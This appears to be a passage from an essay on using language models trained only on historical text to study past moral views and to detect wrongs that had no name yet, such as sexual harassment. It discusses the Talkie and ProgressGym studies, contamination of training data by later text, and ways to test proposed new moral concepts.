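The figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish. The Ranke team trained its models from scratch. Göttlich and colleagues claim that such models reproduce the moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models do, but they report no results on particular moral questions.

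Yakura and colleagues report results for Talkie. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences for the model to complete with a verdict and a reason. One sentence was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Other questions covered contraception, marriage between people of different races and women in high political office. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each question and mostly chose one that matched the model's usual verdict. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing verdicts on 10 of the 12 questions. Answers on euthanasia and spanking were mixed.

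The contrast comes partly from the method. The researchers chose contested topics and forced GPT-5.5 to take a side, because it had declined to in 94 of 300 trial answers. Talkie's answers matched the majority in the oldest available Gallup polls on only five of eight questions, and those polls were all later than its training text. So the study is good evidence that the period a model's training text comes from affects its moral answers, but weaker evidence of what people believed in 1930.

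It also doesn't test for unnamed wrongs. Every question had to make sense to a reader in 1930, so people could already discuss each practice and have a view on it. To test whether a model could identify sexual harassment as a wrong, researchers would need one trained only on text up to about 1973. They would then give it plain descriptions of behaviour like the professor's, along with harmless cases such as a clumsy colleague or a welcome invitation to dinner. The model would pass if it separated the two groups and treated the first as wrong.

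Copyright makes such a model hard to build. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) chose the end of 1930 as their cutoff because older works are in the public domain in the United States. Much of what people wrote between then and 1973 is still under copyright there.

A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the historical models are still weak and might miss a pattern that their training text contained. In one set of results from *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of Talkie scored 22.6 for historical knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Levine and colleagues offer a partial solution. They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design, on recent web pages. If the twin of a 1973 model could separate the harassment cases and the 1973 model could not, the difference in their training text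 would be a more likely explanation than lack of ability.

### Later text in historical models

A success could be misleading too, because modern text can get into the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that seemed anachronistic, but an early version of Talkie still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The current version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Documents can have the wrong date, and new editions of old books often have modern introductions and footnotes. For example, a 1985 introduction to a 1910 novel might explain that the heroine's employer harasses her.

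Modern software can also add modern ideas. Levine and colleagues found that newer programs for reading scanned pages tend to insert modern facts, while older ones make so many mistakes that a model learns much less from each page. They taught Talkie to converse partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. After this training, an earlier version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. If a judge can pass on its preference for lists to the model it trains, it might also pass on its moral views.

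The usual checks look for knowledge of events. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,344 historical events to check whether TypewriterLM has knowledge from after its cutoff. Such a test can detect knowledge of a later war, but it could easily miss a footnote that passes on a recent moral judgment without mentioning any recent event. Researchers would also have to search the training text for the judgment itself.

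### ProgressGym and moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set a more ambitious task, to learn how values change and use that knowledge to keep AI systems from locking in present mistakes. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of those times. They described each model's values using 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions. In their tests, an AI system has to follow these values as they change, predict later ones, or interact with the simulated people without holding back their progress.

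One of their methods extends past changes into the future. If ωₙ is the preference between two answers in century *n*, the version that assumes a steady rate of change predicts:

ωₙ₊₁ = 2ωₙ − ωₙ₋₁

A preference that moved from −1 to +1 between two centuries would reach +3 in the next, a stronger preference in the same direction. But a preference that was +1 in both centuries would stay at +1. If people in every century so far have accepted a practice, this method predicts that they will go on accepting it. It can project a moral change that has already started, but it can't predict the discovery of a wrong that nobody has yet noticed.

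The method did not clearly beat simply keeping up with current values. On the prediction task, it scored 29.5 against 23.3 with the usual kind of preference tuning, but 30.1 against 31.7 with direct preference optimization, a variant that needs no separate reward model. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

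The historical models may be part of the reason. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before it was trained on any 13th-century text. A modern model fine-tuned on historical text has no real cutoff by the standard of *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model trained from scratch. The paper cites Underwood and colleagues, who argue that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism.

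ProgressGym also rewards a system for approaching the values of later centuries, which is reasonable only if later values are better. If Williams is right about the present, a system could score well by learning to accept the current catastrophe.

### Extending principles to new cases

One way past the limit is to apply a principle that people already accept to cases where they have not thought to use it. Paulette Barnes and Margaret Miller did something like this when they drew on the law of race discrimination. Likewise, after the model in the Talkie study endorsed equality in the abstract, participants often pointed out that its judgments about particular groups contradicted that principle.

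A model could search for such contradictions much faster than a person could. It might notice that a company forbids managers to take money from job applicants but ignores managers who demand dates from them. The model could do this without a name for the second practice, but it would have to assume that the two practices are alike in the way that matters.

People can also resolve a contradiction by giving up the principle. Someone who learns that his belief in equality conflicts with his view of women may decide that he never meant equality to go so far. And different principles can lead to opposite conclusions. As Williams points out, if every human organism has a right to life, abortion is a catastrophe. If consciousness matters instead, the slaughter of pigs may be a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor animals count, society may be wronging the women it pressures to continue unwanted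 pregnancies.

### Searching testimony without labels

A model could instead group people's accounts by what happened in them and look for a group that has no name. It might group complaints that clerks had filed under stress, bad manners and personal reasons, because in each one a man with power over a woman's job had touched her. This would have been most useful for sexual harassment in the early 1970s, when some testimony existed but was scattered.

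The method cannot find what nobody recorded. Yakura and colleagues warn that old text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions, because others had less chance to write, publish or have their papers preserved. Scanning errors and filters remove more text. Similar complaints also don't necessarily point to a wrong. Employees may complain in similar terms about a manager who bullies them and one who makes them arrive on time, and a learner that detected only their unhappiness might group the two together.

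### Comparing experiences in a group

Lin Farley's students found the pattern in their experiences by talking to each other. Such conversations can produce new testimony, because a woman who hears another's story may tell her own for the first time. They also change how each woman explains what happened to her.

Suppose eight women in a class on women and work have each lost a job because of a man's behaviour, and each believes that this happens to only one woman in 20. Each may reasonably attribute her own loss to bad luck or to something she did. If the belief were true, and the eight were a random sample, the chance that all of them had lost a job this way would be about 1 in 26 billion. Women with such experiences may be more likely to take the class, but even if they were ten times as likely to enrol, the chance would be only about 1 in 5,000. The women would have good reason to think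 that their experience was common and not their own fault.

Groups can also mislead their members. People who speak later have heard the earlier accounts, and may remember or describe their own cases in the same way. Asking everyone to write an account before the discussion would reduce this. The accounts also depend on who attends. Berenstain's complaint that the usual history of harassment leaves out race is a reason to compare accounts between groups as well as within one.

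A woman who talks to a chatbot has nobody to compare experiences with, although the company that runs it may have thousands of similar conversations. The company could search them for patterns and tell users when others describe the same thing. But people would have to trust the company with private accounts of their marriages and jobs, and it would have little reason to publicise a pattern that made its own managers or customers look bad.

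### Discovered and invented wrongs

Any method that can find new wrongs may also label things as wrong that are not. Old text contains many such mistakes. Talkie completed a sentence about interracial marriage by calling it unsuccessful, on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. A learner that relied on the text of 1930 would have treated such marriages as a problem to remedy.

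Williams describes two imaginary antisemites who both favour genocide. One believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy, and the other that rejecting Jesus is a crime deserving death. He considers them about equally guilty. Their errors differ in kind, though, because historical evidence can refute the belief in a conspiracy but can't show what rejecting Jesus deserves.

The same two-part check applies to a proposed wrong. The factual part is to check whether people described the experience before they had a name for it, and whether the concept predicts anything new. If harassment explains why women leave one supervisor's department, the departures should stop there when he moves and start in his new department. The claim that interracial marriage is harmful would do badly on this test if hostile neighbours and laws explained the couples' troubles better than the marriage did.

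The moral side has weaker tests. We can ask whether the supposed victims object, and whether those who defend the practice would accept being subjected to it. Interracial couples did not object to their own marriages, which counts against calling those marriages wrong. But a woman whose husband controls her may not object either, and pigs cannot tell us whether they object to being farmed. People who deny that there are objective moral facts can also use these tests, though they would say that the tests help us choose a concept we can defend rather than discover a wrong.

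Researchers might be able to test how reliable a method is by running it on text from before 1931 and comparing the candidate wrongs it produces with those that people recognise now. If it produced 50 candidates and people today accepted 10, the researchers could not count the other 40 all as errors, because some might be real wrongs that people have yet to recognise.

People may also be reluctant to apply the lesson to themselves. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues with 240 participants, those who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs from 5.54 to 5.39. But the two groups hardly differed in how much the conversation made them reconsider their own values, although one participant who had talked to Talkie wondered which present beliefs would shock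 future generations.

Williams therefore wants societies to make moral and scientific progress faster and to avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. His example of such a decision is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. A developer could treat newly proposed moral concepts the same way, keeping them in a library that a chatbot consults and removing each one after a few years unless the people it was meant to help wanted to keep it.
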